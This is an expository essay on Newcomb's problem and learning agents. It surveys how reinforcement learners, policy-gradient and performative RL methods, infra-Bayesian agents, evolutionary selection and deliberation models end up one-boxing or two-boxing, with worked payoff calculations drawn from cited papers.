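Suppose the money is invested out of the overseer's sight, so that it sees only the act. At R = 0.9, an overseer that uses evidential decision theory gives a score of 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. Because the act causes the score, even a causal agent takes one box. An overseer that uses causal decision theory assigns the same probability p to the million being there whichever act it sees. It gives p × 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 more for two-boxing, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes.

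Oesterheld does not model the learning process, but his distinction also applies to a learner that averages its scores. If the scores are the observed payouts, the learner learns to take one box. If a causal overseer assigns the scores from the act alone, holding p constant, two-boxing averages 1,000 more and the learner takes both. A learner that follows the law of effect therefore reaches the evidential answer about the money only if its rewards reflect the money or an evidential estimate of it.

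An overseer who believes in causal decision theory will also think, after seeing the agent take one box, that the box was probably full, and her best estimate of the payout is $900,000. But if she scores the agent accurately, she will encourage one-boxing, which she considers a mistake. To encourage two-boxing, she has to give scores that she knows are poor estimates. Oesterheld suggests that she might prefer to do so, since getting the agent to choose correctly is arguably her main goal.

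Designers who want the overseer's theory to prevail should have the overseer give the score before it observes the outcome. Oesterheld notes that the scores will then be less accurate, which may slow down learning. If the overseer uses both the act and the outcome, both its theory and the agent's need to be the ones the designers want.

### What the one-boxing result assumes

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that one version of Newcomb's problem fits the standard model of reinforcement learning, the study of algorithms that learn from reward. In this model, called a Markov decision process, rewards depend only on the current situation and the act. Newcomb's problem fits it when the predictor forecasts the act with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. One-boxing is then just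 the option that pays the learner more.

The argument that a learner will come to take one box relies on four assumptions:

1. The learner faces many similar rounds, each with a fresh prediction. If a single prediction made before the first round settled the contents for all of them, the contents would not vary with the act.
2. It receives a reward only for the act it takes, and does not work out what the other act would have paid.
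3. The predictor foresees exploratory acts as accurately as habitual ones. A policy-reading predictor, which knows the learner's probabilities of acting but not how a random draw from them comes out, does not meet this condition.
4. The learner has no causal model telling it that the contents were fixed before it acted, or makes no use of one.

A causal decision theorist can accept the first and third assumptions, which are about the problem, and still take two boxes in every round. She disagrees with the learner because she rejects the other two as a way to decide. She knows that the contents were fixed and uses that knowledge to work out what each act would pay.

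A program may also take one box repeatedly without having learned to. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. They gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It calculated from these which policy would earn the most, so it had nothing to learn from the rounds. It took one box whenever the accuracy was above 0.55.

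### When the predictor learns from past choices

If a predictor bases its forecasts on what the agent did in earlier rounds, taking one box now makes the predictor more likely to fill the opaque box in later rounds. A causal decision theorist who cares about those rounds then has an ordinary causal reason to take one box, because doing so builds her reputation as a one-boxer.

Suppose the predictor has a 90% chance of forecasting that the agent will repeat her last act, and a 10% chance of forecasting the opposite. If she takes both boxes now, she gains $1,000 and lowers the chance that the next box is full from 0.9 to 0.1, which costs her $800,000 in the next round. Let d be the value to her now of a dollar in the next round. She should take one box if

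d × 800,000 > 1,000

that is, if d is greater than 1/800. She will take both only if she cares almost nothing about the next round.

If she knows which round is the last, she takes both boxes in it, because she has no reputation left to protect. With this predictor, she still takes one box in every earlier round, and has a 90% chance of finding the million in the last one. But a cleverer predictor might also know which round is the last and expect her to take both boxes then, whatever she did before. Her choice in the second-to-last round would then have no effect on whether the million is there in the last, so she would take both boxes in the second-to-last round too. If the predictor foresees this as well, the same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the first.

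Neal excludes reputation from Newcomb's problem by stipulating that participants have no motive to influence future predictions about them, which he thinks probably means that each person can take part only once. A causal decision theorist who takes one box for the sake of her reputation is therefore still following her theory. If the predictor makes a new forecast each round without using her record, and her choices don't affect later rounds in any other way, she takes both boxes every time, however far ahead she looks.

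A learner that considers only the current payout can make the opposite mistake when the predictor does use the learner's record. Suppose it has settled into one-boxing and occasionally takes both boxes at random. These rounds mostly follow rounds in which it took one box, so the opaque box is full 90% of the time. Two-boxing then pays about $901,000 on average and one-boxing about $900,000. The learner sees the extra $1,000 but does not connect the empty box in the next round with what it did in this one. To learn that one-boxing pays better, it would have to remember its previous act and count later payouts as part of an act's reward.

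## When does trial and error lead to both boxes?

A learner that tracks the average payoff of each act learns to take one box if the predictor foresees even its random choices. If the predictor knows only the learner's policy (its probability of choosing each act), two-boxing earns more on average than one-boxing under any policy. A learner that compares the two acts will therefore shift toward two-boxing and away from the policy that earns it the most.

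Bell and colleagues model problems of this kind as what they call Newcomblike decision processes. Rewards in these processes can also depend directly on the policy, unlike in a Markov decision process.

The main example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively that day. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat the car the same way on both kinds of day. In this experiment, careful driving may prevent many accidents and add little to journey times. But once cars of this type always drive carefully and everyone knows it, other drivers cut in front of them more often. Journeys then take much longer than they did on careful days in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

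### The same gap at every policy

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. Let p be the probability that the learner's policy gives to one-boxing. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, which is Aaronson's rule. The average payoffs are:

One-boxing = p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 = 10p

Two-boxing = p × 15 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 + 10p

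The policy as a whole takes one box with probability p and both with probability 1 − p, so it earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 9.75 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing in every row, because it adds the transparent box and changes nothing else. But the policy earns more when it one-boxes more often.

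Suppose a learner takes one box by default and explores in 5% of rounds by taking both. It earns 9.75 per round. When it explores, it usually finds the opaque box full, because the predictor filled it for an agent that nearly always one-boxes. Two-boxing therefore averages 14.5, and the learner makes it the default. Now p is 0.05 and the opaque box is usually empty. The learner's earnings fall to 5.25 per round, but one-boxing averages 0.5 when it tries it again, so it has no reason to switch back.

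With the usual sums, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the learner's policy, while earnings range from $1,000 to $1,000,000 depending on the policy. The $1,000 gap is hard to detect because single payouts can differ by a million dollars. A learner that explored in 5% of rounds would need about 4 million rounds before the gap was twice its standard error, and chance could make either act look better long before then.

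### What random exploration measures

Exploration works here like a randomised experiment. It varies the act while keeping the policy, and so the chance that the opaque box is full, the same. The learner therefore measures the effect of taking the transparent box once the prediction is fixed, not the effect of being an agent that often takes it. A causal decision theorist cares about the first effect.

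This is compatible with Oesterheld's result that doing what has worked well leads to evidential decision theory. As long as the policy stays the same, an act chosen by a random draw that the predictor did not foresee is no evidence about what is in the box. Each act then has the same expected value under evidential and causal decision theory, as it does for Neal's participant who knows that she belongs to the group that one-boxes 80% of the time.

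A predictor might also foresee some of the random draws. A computer program usually calculates its "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and a predictor that knew the seed could work out the draw in advance. Let k be the probability that the predictor foresees the draw. If it doesn't, it fills the box with probability p as before. The average payoff of one-boxing minus that of two-boxing is then

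10k − 5

The learner is drawn towards one-boxing if k, the share of its random draws that the predictor foresees, is above 1/2, and towards two-boxing if k is below 1/2. With the usual sums, one-boxing pays 1,000,000 × k − 1,000 more than two-boxing on average, so the threshold falls to 1/1000. One-boxing therefore pays better even if the predictor foresees just one random draw in 500.

### Where a learner can settle

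Bell and colleagues proved a theorem about the policies that value-based learners can settle on. It assumes that, in the long run, the learner almost always takes an act with the highest estimated value. It also assumes that if the learner's policy settles, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the second condition if they try every act infinitely often, shrink their updates at a suitable rate, and face rewards that vary continuously with the policy. A learner can meet both conditions by exploring less and less often but never stopping, for example by exploring with probability 1/n in round n.

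Under these conditions, a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that takes only acts that are best given that the learner is following that policy. Suppose the learner settles on a policy under which some act yields d less reward than the best act. The learner's estimates eventually become accurate enough to place that act at least d/2 below the best one. From then on, the learner takes the worse act only to explore, and exploration fades to zero. The policy it settles on therefore gives that act a probability of zero.

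Always one-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would get 15 by taking both boxes and only 10 by taking one. No mixture of the two acts is ratifiable either, since two-boxing is better by 5 at every p. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy, because an agent with that policy gets 5 by taking both boxes and would get nothing by taking one. If the learner settles on a policy, it will be this one, which earns less than any other.

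Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists when rewards vary continuously with the policy. There can be several, and some may be better than others. In one of their examples, an agent plays a game against an opponent who chooses with the same probabilities. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, because an agent that switched to *a* while its opponent kept choosing *b* would get nothing. A learner can therefore settle on *b* and earn 1 when it could earn 2.

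The theorem requires that the learner never stop exploring entirely. If it may stop, its estimates need to be accurate only for the acts it keeps taking, and those acts must pay equally well. Any policy that always takes the same act, including one-boxing, meets this requirement. For example, a learner might take both boxes for its first 20 rounds, earning 5 each time, and then try one box and earn 10. If it never experiments again, it will keep one-boxing and never discover that unexpectedly switching to both boxes would pay 15.

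Giving up exploration does not help in every problem. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, the reward for both acts falls as the policy moves away from an even mixture, but one act always gives 1 more than the other. The best policy takes the better-rewarded act 50.5% of the time. A learner can't settle on that policy even without exploring, because it takes both acts regularly and will learn that one gives more.

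### Leaving one box without settling on two

The theorem shows that a learner cannot settle on one-boxing, but it does not guarantee that the learner will reach two-boxing. Whether it does depends on how it updates its estimates and its policy.

One method that leads to taking both boxes comes from research on performative reinforcement learning, in which the environment also responds to the learner's policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a policy as *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, and *performatively optimal* if no other policy earns more once the environment has responded. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is performatively stable and always one-boxing is performatively optimal.

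Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version of Hedge, an algorithm that repeatedly shifts probability towards the acts with higher values under the current policy. For a problem with a single situation, he compared the learner's average earnings per round with what it would have earned by following one fixed policy while the environment still responded to the policies the learner actually used. The shortfall shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, however abruptly the environment responds. In Newcomb's problem, the learner would have earned 5 more in each round where it one-boxed if it had two-boxed instead, so the shortfall can disappear only if the fraction of rounds in which it one-boxes shrinks towards zero.

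A learner that averages each act's payouts over its whole history can instead alternate between one-boxing and two-boxing. Suppose it explores in 5% of rounds and has been one-boxing by default for a long time. Its exploratory rounds raise the average for two-boxing above the average for one-boxing, so it changes its default. The opaque box is now usually empty, so the average for two-boxing falls. The average for one-boxing hardly changes, because it comes from many earlier rounds with a full box. Two-boxing soon has the lower average again, and the learner returns to one-boxing until further exploration restarts the cycle.

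In the long run, the two averages balance when one-boxing is the default in about 94% of rounds. The learner never settles, but it then earns about 9.5 per round. It does so well because its averages combine rounds from periods with different policies. Most of its one-boxing rounds come from periods when the box was usually full, and more than half of its two-boxing rounds come from periods when it was usually empty, so over the whole history its acts are evidence about the contents.

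Whether trial and error leads to both boxes depends on how the learner starts and how much it remembers. If it starts out two-boxing by default, one-boxing looks bad whenever it tries it, so it will probably never switch. A learner that gives more weight to recent rounds can also get stuck two-boxing. If it happens to try one-boxing several times during a spell of two-boxing, it will mostly find the opaque box empty, and its estimate of what one-boxing pays may fall below what two-boxing then pays.

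Bell and colleagues considered a learner whose exploration fades away and whose share of rounds for each act settles. They proved that all acts whose shares settle above zero must earn the same reward when the learner always takes them. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so only one of the two acts can have a share that settles above zero. Their conditions allow that act to be one-boxing, with ever rarer spells of two-boxing.

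They also simulated softmax learners, which give each act a probability that rises smoothly with its estimate and gradually become less random. In many problems these learners settled on a ratifiable policy if their randomness faded slowly enough. One such problem was a version of the story about Death in which the man would rather die in Aleppo than in Damascus. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and learners whose randomness faded slowly found it reliably.

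In other problems, learners cannot settle. If dying is equally bad in both cities, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability 1/2. A learner that favours the act with the higher estimate, except when it occasionally explores, never gives both cities equal probability, so it keeps switching between them. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts in which softmax learners move away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they come close to it, and proved that these learners never settle.

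Even the long-run share of each act may never converge. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10, simulated learners kept cycling among the three moves in longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues suspect the cycling goes on forever but have not proved it.

### The term that the usual gradient leaves out

Many learning algorithms adjust the policy directly instead of choosing acts by their estimated values. Policy-gradient methods estimate the slope of expected reward, or how fast it changes with the policy, and move the policy in the direction that increases it. Bell and colleagues leave these learners to future work, so the calculation below is an illustration and not one of their results.

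In Newcomb's problem the policy earns p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p). A small increase in p changes this in two ways. It moves probability from two-boxing to one-boxing, and it makes the predictor more likely to fill the box. The product rule of calculus separates the two effects:

Effect of the change in acts = 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5

Effect of the change in the prediction = p × 10 + (1 − p) × 10 = 10

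True slope = −5 + 10 = 5

The usual method assumes that each act's payoff does not depend on the policy. It therefore includes only the −5 and lowers p step by step until the learner almost always takes both boxes, with each step reducing the learner's earnings. For example, a learner at p = 0.5 earns 7.5. If it moved to p = 0.51 and the box were still full half the time, it would earn 7.45, so the usual method lowers p instead. But the predictor would also fill the box slightly more often, which adds 0.1, so the learner would in fact earn 7.55.

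Cooper and colleagues' condition for participants who might be simulations also uses the true slope. Such a participant can be content with one-boxing because she counts her policy's effect on the prediction, an effect that the usual gradient omits.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derived the full slope for problems in which the environment responds to the policy. Their formula contains the usual term, a term for the policy's effect on rewards, and a term for its effect on how one situation leads to the next. Newcomb's problem has only one situation, so the last term is zero, and the term for the effect on rewards accounts for the missing 10.

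A learning algorithm based on this formula was tested in a simulated grid world against two methods that look for stable policies. After 1,000 rounds of updates, the algorithm's policy had a value of about 18, while one rival method stayed near zero and the other improved little.

The algorithm requires information about how rewards change with the policy. In Newcomb's problem, that means a model of how the predictor responds, which the payouts from individual acts do not provide. The proof that the algorithm works also requires the environment to respond smoothly, so it does not cover Nozick's predictor, which leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises at all. Even with a smooth response, Basu and colleagues guarantee only that the learner gets within a certain distance of the best policy.

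### Learners that compare whole policies

A learner doesn't need a model of the predictor if it tries out whole policies and compares their earnings. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) estimate the slope by running slightly different policies and dividing the difference in earnings by the difference between the policies. At p = 0.5 and p = 0.51, the policies earn 7.50 and 7.55, and dividing 0.05 by 0.01 gives the correct slope of 5.

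This takes much more data. Single payouts range from 0 to 15, so the learner would need about 100,000 rounds with each policy before a difference of 0.05 in average payout was twice its standard error. In Newcomb's problem, it could instead compare always one-boxing, which pays exactly 10, with always two-boxing, which pays exactly 5. One round of each would be enough if the predictor read the new policy before each round.

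Chen and Huang prove that their method finds the best policy if the learner also receives a bonus for randomising that is large enough relative to how strongly the environment reacts. The best policy here is the one that does best with the bonus included.

A causal decision theorist can accept what such a learner does, as long as each prediction comes after the learner has fixed its policy for the round. In that case, choosing the policy causes the box to be full or empty, just as buying the lock did. Comparing policies by trial and error lets the learner find out what binding itself to a policy is worth without calculating it. But when the random draw selects taking one box, taking both would still pay more in that round, so the learner has to keep following its policy without reconsidering.

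Aryal and colleagues tested another agent that chooses whole policies. They based it on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision that Vanessa Kosoy and others set out in 2020 for agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also keep a set of hypotheses without giving them probabilities, and it then judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst hypothesis in the set:

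Value of a policy = the lowest expected reward it has under any hypothesis in the set

The agent calculates this value for each candidate policy, picks the policy with the highest value, and draws its act from that policy.

In their Newcomb problem, with 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one, the predictor reads the agent's policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R), where R is its accuracy. A policy that one-boxes with probability p therefore earns

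11 − 10R + p × (20R − 11)

The average payoff rises with p, the probability of one-boxing, if the predictor's accuracy R is above 0.55. At R = 0.9, always one-boxing earns 9 on average and always two-boxing earns 2. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent earned about as much as the best policy could at each accuracy tested.

The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the worst case was the same as the expected case. It took one box because it evaluated whole policies with a correct model of the predictor. An ordinary Bayesian agent that evaluated policies this way would have chosen the same one.

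Judging by the worst case would matter if the agent did not know the predictor's accuracy, R. If it knew only that R was between 0.5 and 0.9, always one-boxing would guarantee it at least 5 on average, and always two-boxing at least 2. Choosing each option half the time at random would guarantee 5.5, because the predictor would then fill the box half the time whatever its accuracy. The agent would therefore toss a coin. If it knew that R was at least 0.6, it would always take one box.

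In a different experiment, where the agent did have something to learn, it chose repeatedly between two options. One gave a reward more often, but in dangerous worlds it occasionally led to a loss of 1,000. When nearly all worlds were dangerous, the agent's median regret was 9.6, against about 610 for a Bayesian agent that wrongly thought danger very unlikely. When nearly all worlds were safe, the agent's median regret was 39.6 because of its caution, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

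### Agents that predict their own acts

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that predicts its own behaviour as well as its environment. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole "universe", including both how the agent acts and how everything else behaves. After every round, the agent updates its beliefs on what it did and what it observed. It plans using evidential decision theory.

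The agent's act can therefore change its beliefs about things the act doesn't influence. Suppose it gives equal probability to two universes. In one, it takes one box and the predictor has filled the opaque box. In the other, it takes both and the predictor has left the opaque box empty. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, it expects 10 if it one-boxes and 5 if it two-boxes, so it takes one box. Meulemans and colleagues' main example is the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, where the agent cooperates for the same reason.

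The result depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If the agent treats its own policy and the rest of the world as independent, it learns nothing about the box from its own act. It expects 5 from one-boxing and 10 from two-boxing, so it takes both boxes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with such beliefs, their agent behaves exactly like a conventional one that leaves itself out of its model of the world.

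They argue that the beliefs should not be independent. A universe with several similar agents has a shorter description than one in which every agent is different, so an agent that considers simpler universes more probable will expect others to resemble it. They prove that a standard way of favouring simplicity always produces some connection between the agent's policy and its environment, but the connection may not be strong enough to favour one-boxing against a particular predictor.

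The agent's predictions become accurate if it gives some probability from the start to the universe it is in. This assumption is demanding because that universe contains the agent and any other agents trying to predict it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable set of hypotheses exists, but only for an idealised agent that no one could run as a program. The agent must also give some probability to every possible sequence of acts and observations. Otherwise it could not work out what to expect from an act it was certain not to perform.

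Trial and error can lead an agent to take both boxes even when the predictions are accurate. If the agent keeps choosing at random and the predictor knows only the probability of each choice, the agent will learn that the opaque box is full equally often whether it takes one box or both. Its choice is then no longer evidence about the contents, so an agent that plans by evidential decision theory will take both boxes. If the agent never randomises, a predictor that knows its policy also knows its choice. The agent then finds the opaque box full whenever it one-boxes, and has no reason to stop.

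An agent that always takes one box gets no new evidence about what two-boxing would pay. Its expectations about two-boxing still come from the beliefs it started with, and it may never find out if these are wrong. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent convinced that any change in its behaviour would bring disaster will never make the change that could prove it wrong.

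## What can experience teach if the prediction came before the learning?

Suppose a predictor examines a learner once, before the first round, and predicts which act the learner will finally settle on. Based on that prediction, it either fills the opaque box in every round or leaves it empty in every round. If it predicted one-boxing, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If it predicted two-boxing, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000. Either way, a learner that tries each act once sees that two-boxing pays $1,000 more, and the payoffs stay the same in every later round.

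The learners that came to take one box needed a new prediction in each round, but here the only prediction was made before the learning began. Trying out whole policies doesn't help either. Learners could discover the value of one-boxing that way because the predictor read each new policy before the round. A single fixed prediction stays the same whatever policy the learner tries, so always two-boxing earns $1,000 a round more than always one-boxing.

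If the learner will try both acts and keep the better one, a good predictor can foresee that it will end up taking both boxes, and so leaves the opaque box empty. The learner then earns about $1,000 a round for as long as it plays. A learner with a fixed habit of one-boxing would probably have earned $1,000,000 a round, but this one can't find that out from its own payouts, because it has only played under one forecast.

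An observer who watches many learners can discover that those who settle on one-boxing earn more. Suppose that 1,000 learners settle on each act and that the forecasts are right 90% of the time. Some learners settle on one-boxing because they never explore, others because their designers gave them the habit. The one-boxers average $900,000 a round and the two-boxers $101,000. Yet every one-boxer would have earned $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and every two-boxer would have earned $1,000 less by taking only one. The observer compares learners that had different forecasts, while each learner compares two acts under the same forecast.

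Evidential decision theory does little to help the learner. After opening the opaque box in the first round, the learner knows what the box will hold in every later round, so its later choices are no longer evidence about the contents. A learner that follows evidential decision theory therefore takes both boxes from the second round on, as it would if the boxes were transparent, and a good predictor foresees that too.

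### Selection among agents

If agents that earn more also leave more descendants, one-boxing can spread without any agent noticing its advantage. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, modelled a population of predictors matched at random with a population of players, whose types the predictors can observe. One type of player follows the "Backtracking Principle", so it allows for its own predictability when it calculates expected payoffs, and takes one box. The other ignores its predictability, following the "Disconnection Principle", and takes both. Evolution favours the one-boxing type. Albert and Heiner also give a causal analysis to prove that this result does not depend on unusual assumptions about causation.

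A causal decision theorist can accept the result, because a player's type exists before the prediction and influences it. Suppose that players leave descendants in proportion to their winnings and that the predictor is right 90% of the time. One-boxers then multiply about 8.9 times as fast as two-boxers. The descendants of a single one-boxer among a million two-boxers would be in the majority after seven generations, even though each of them could have won another $1,000 by taking the second box.

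Selection has this effect only if the predictor tells individuals apart. Neal's impersonal predictor fills everyone's box if most of the population takes one box, and nobody's otherwise. Two-boxers therefore always earn $1,000 more than one-boxers. In a population of one-boxers they would spread slowly, with an advantage of 0.1% per generation, until they became the majority and the predictor stopped filling the boxes. One-boxers would then earn nothing and die out, and everyone remaining would earn $1,000.

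Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated selection among agents facing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The first box held 1,000, and the predictor put 10,000 in the second if it expected the agent to take only that box on seeing both full. The predictor was right 99% of the time. Topper started with 3,000 agents, half following causal decision theory and half following functional decision theory, and had them play 100 rounds per generation. The program then copied 1% of the agents, with high earners more likely to be copied, removed 1%, with low earners more likely to be removed, and gave 0.1% a new type at random.

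The functional decision theorists averaged about 9,910 per round and the causal decision theorists 1,100, so the functional decision theorists soon dominated. They did so even when the population began with none of them. In six further runs, Topper drew the prizes at random and the accuracy at random from between 50% and 100%, and functional decision theory quickly took over in three. For accuracy R, leaving the small prize behind pays more on average if

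(2R − 1) × large prize > R × small prize

When this condition fails, functional decision theorists take both boxes as well, and neither type has an advantage.

Topper also ran a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. Functional decision theorists cooperate only when they are confident enough that their opponent is one too, which seldom happens while they are rare. When causal decision theorists started as nine-tenths of the population, functional decision theorists took over only because the random changes of type kept adding more of them. Without those changes, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. A lone one-boxer in Newcomb's problem doesn't face this obstacle, because its payoff depends on the predictor and not on how many other one-boxers there are.

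Topper hopes such simulations can settle the dispute by experiment instead of philosophical argument, but both sides could have worked out the result in advance from the payoffs. The simulation varies an agent's type before the predictor reads it, as Greene's test of theories does, and a causal decision theorist already accepts the result of Greene's test.

Selection also favours different dispositions depending on which problems a population meets. Greene argues that evidential decision theory is not vindicated by the money its followers make in Newcomb's problem, because their success does not carry over to other problems. In a world full of demons like the one in Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, who reward people for being disposed to take both boxes, selection would produce two-boxers.

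### One choice and other people's results

Someone who faces Newcomb's problem only once has no payouts of her own to learn from. She may have a record of what happened to other people, but she needs to know whether it applies to her.

The dialogue *Newcomb University* makes fun of a causal decision theorist who ignores such a record. An expert in avoiding electric shocks explains that experts put their fingers in certain sockets and get shocked, while children, animals and first-year students keep theirs out and don't. The expert still calls the others "by and large irrational". A two-boxer can reply that the record may show which people get good treatment without showing what either act causes, though anyone who reads it would still want to know which group she belongs to.

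What past results can teach depends partly on what the earlier people knew. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* describes Newcomb's Soda, in which each subject in a trial drinks one of two sodas without knowing which. One soda creates an unconscious inclination towards chocolate ice cream, and whoever drank it wins a million dollars. Choosing vanilla earns a small extra sum. The post recommends chocolate on evidential grounds, but makes an exception if earlier subjects, unlike us, did not know that soda and ice cream were connected. Those subjects followed their inclination. Someone who chooses chocolate *because* of the statistics has a reason they lacked, so their results may be weak evidence of which soda she drank.

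In Newcomb's problem, too, a predictor's record with people who chose on impulse is weak evidence about someone who has studied the problem for a year, unless the predictor has also done well with people like that. Neal covers this by requiring that R hold for the agent given everything she knows about herself, but a real person would have to check whether it does.

What an agent can learn also depends on how the data were collected. Watching similar agents make their own choices is enough for an evidential decision theorist, but according to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, a causal decision theorist would want an experiment in which someone assigns the acts at random and the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. In that experiment, two-boxing would earn $1,000 more. If *decision rules* were instead assigned at random before the predictor examined anyone,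 one-boxing rules would earn far more. Random mutation followed by selection resembles this last experiment, which is why it favours one-boxers.

### The last problem an agent will meet

An agent may have a long history with predictors and know that this is its last Newcomb problem. If it took one box only to keep a good reputation, it now has no reason to, and a predictor that foresees this will leave the opaque box empty. A learner that merely repeats what has paid best still takes one box in the last round, because its stored averages favour one-boxing and it ignores the future. If the predictor is still accurate, the learner probably gets the million.

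If the predictor begins with a guess and improves by watching, it is fair to say that the agent with no reputation to protect doesn't care enough about the future, because an agent that cares only about the first round loses nothing in that round by taking both boxes. But if the predictor is accurate from the start, impatience doesn't explain the loss. Even an agent that cares only about the present round would get more in that round if it were predictably a one-boxer.

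An agent that knows a predictor it has never met will be accurate must have learned this somehow, perhaps by facing many predictors one after another. It would then also have learned that one-boxing goes with a full box. If it treats its acts as causes of whatever regularly accompanies them, it will take one box when it faces the new predictor too. A causal decision theorist with the same history would take both boxes, because she knows that her acts do not cause the regularity.

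A causal decision theorist can do better if the predictor is still watching while she thinks. If she decides early to take only one box, and doesn't reconsider, the predictor can see her decision before it fills the box. A program could learn to do this by practising on many smaller problems of the same kind, including some where deciding before it has finished thinking leads to a better result. If the program works this out only after the predictor has finished, it can gain only the extra $1,000.

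### Deliberation as learning

In the usual version of the problem, the agent deliberates only after the prediction has been made. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the agent can still learn something while deliberating, without observing anything new, and that this can lead an *evidential* decision theorist to take both boxes.

The idea comes from Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells, who argued that her choice is no longer a sign of the prediction once she knows her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this self-knowledge a metatickle, after an imagined tickle that people feel exactly when the million is in the box.

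Eells and Jeffrey did not explain in enough detail how she acquires this knowledge, and Brian Skyrms showed that deliberation may stop too soon. In his model, the agent has a probability, q, that she will take both boxes. It rises while two-boxing has the higher expected value and falls while one-boxing does. Let g be the gap between her probability that the box is full if she takes one and her probability that it is full if she takes both. On the evidential calculation, one-boxing is then better by

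g × 1,000,000 − 1,000

With a 90% accurate predictor, g starts at 0.8, so q falls. Skyrms assumed that g shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain what she will do. When g reaches 0.001, the two acts are equally good and deliberation stops. For instance, if g equals 3.2 × q × (1 − q), this happens when q is about 1 in 3,200. She becomes almost, but never completely, sure that she will take one box. She ends up taking both only if she starts out nearly certain that she will.

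Huttegger instead assumes that the gap g shrinks as the agent learns about her own inclinations, whether or not she is close to a decision, and that it does not grow back. When the two acts are equally good, she keeps thinking, because a remaining correlation means there may be more to learn. If g halves at every step, it is below 0.001 after ten steps. Two-boxing then has the higher expected value, q starts to rise, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes, though she may have leaned strongly towards one box along the way.

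This works only if deliberation can reveal nearly everything that connects her act with the prediction. Huttegger says that an agent acts "with integrity" if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts as correct. If she believes the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can discover herself, she doesn't think she is acting with integrity. Evidential decision theory may then still tell her to take one box. Huttegger thinks this belief puts her in the odd position of watching her own choice partly from the outside, though he doesn't call the belief irrational.

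With the usual sums, the condition is very hard to meet. A gap of only 0.01 makes one-boxing better by $9,000, so the conflict remains if the predictor keeps even a slight advantage over her self-knowledge. Neal's version of the problem rules out the reconciliation because it requires R to hold given everything the agent knows about herself, however long she deliberates, so g stays at 0.8.

Lewis accepted that an agent with full self-knowledge cannot face a Newcomb problem, but he thought that decision theory should also advise people without it. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of both theories, and that causal decision theory is demanding too, since it requires the agent to weigh every relevant causal relationship. This is a reasonable way to compare ideals, but the two theories still give opposite advice to someone who cannot see all of her own motives.

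It is also unclear why an evidential decision theorist would keep deliberating. At the start, she expects $900,000 if she takes one box at once. If she foresees that further thought will lead her to take both, she expects $101,000 from continuing. By her own standard, she should be willing to pay a large sum to stop, much as she would pay not to look inside the box. Huttegger could answer that a rational choice has to use all the available information, but that requirement goes beyond maximising evidential value.

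Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, confirms Huttegger's result for Newcomb's problem but finds that it does not extend to Death in Damascus. In her version, the agent is in Damascus, surviving has a utility of 10, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. Under plain evidential decision theory, the agent should stay, because Death will probably be waiting in whichever city the agent chooses and staying avoids the loss of 1. Under one developed form of causal decision theory, the agent should flee with probability 0.474.

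Khan applies Huttegger's model to an evidential decision theorist in this position. Her choice depends on the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and the probability that he is there if she flees. Suppose these probabilities move towards each other by equal steps, so that their sum stays constant. She ends up staying if the sum is above 0.9 and fleeing if it is below 0.9. If Death is 99% accurate, the probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, so she ends up staying.

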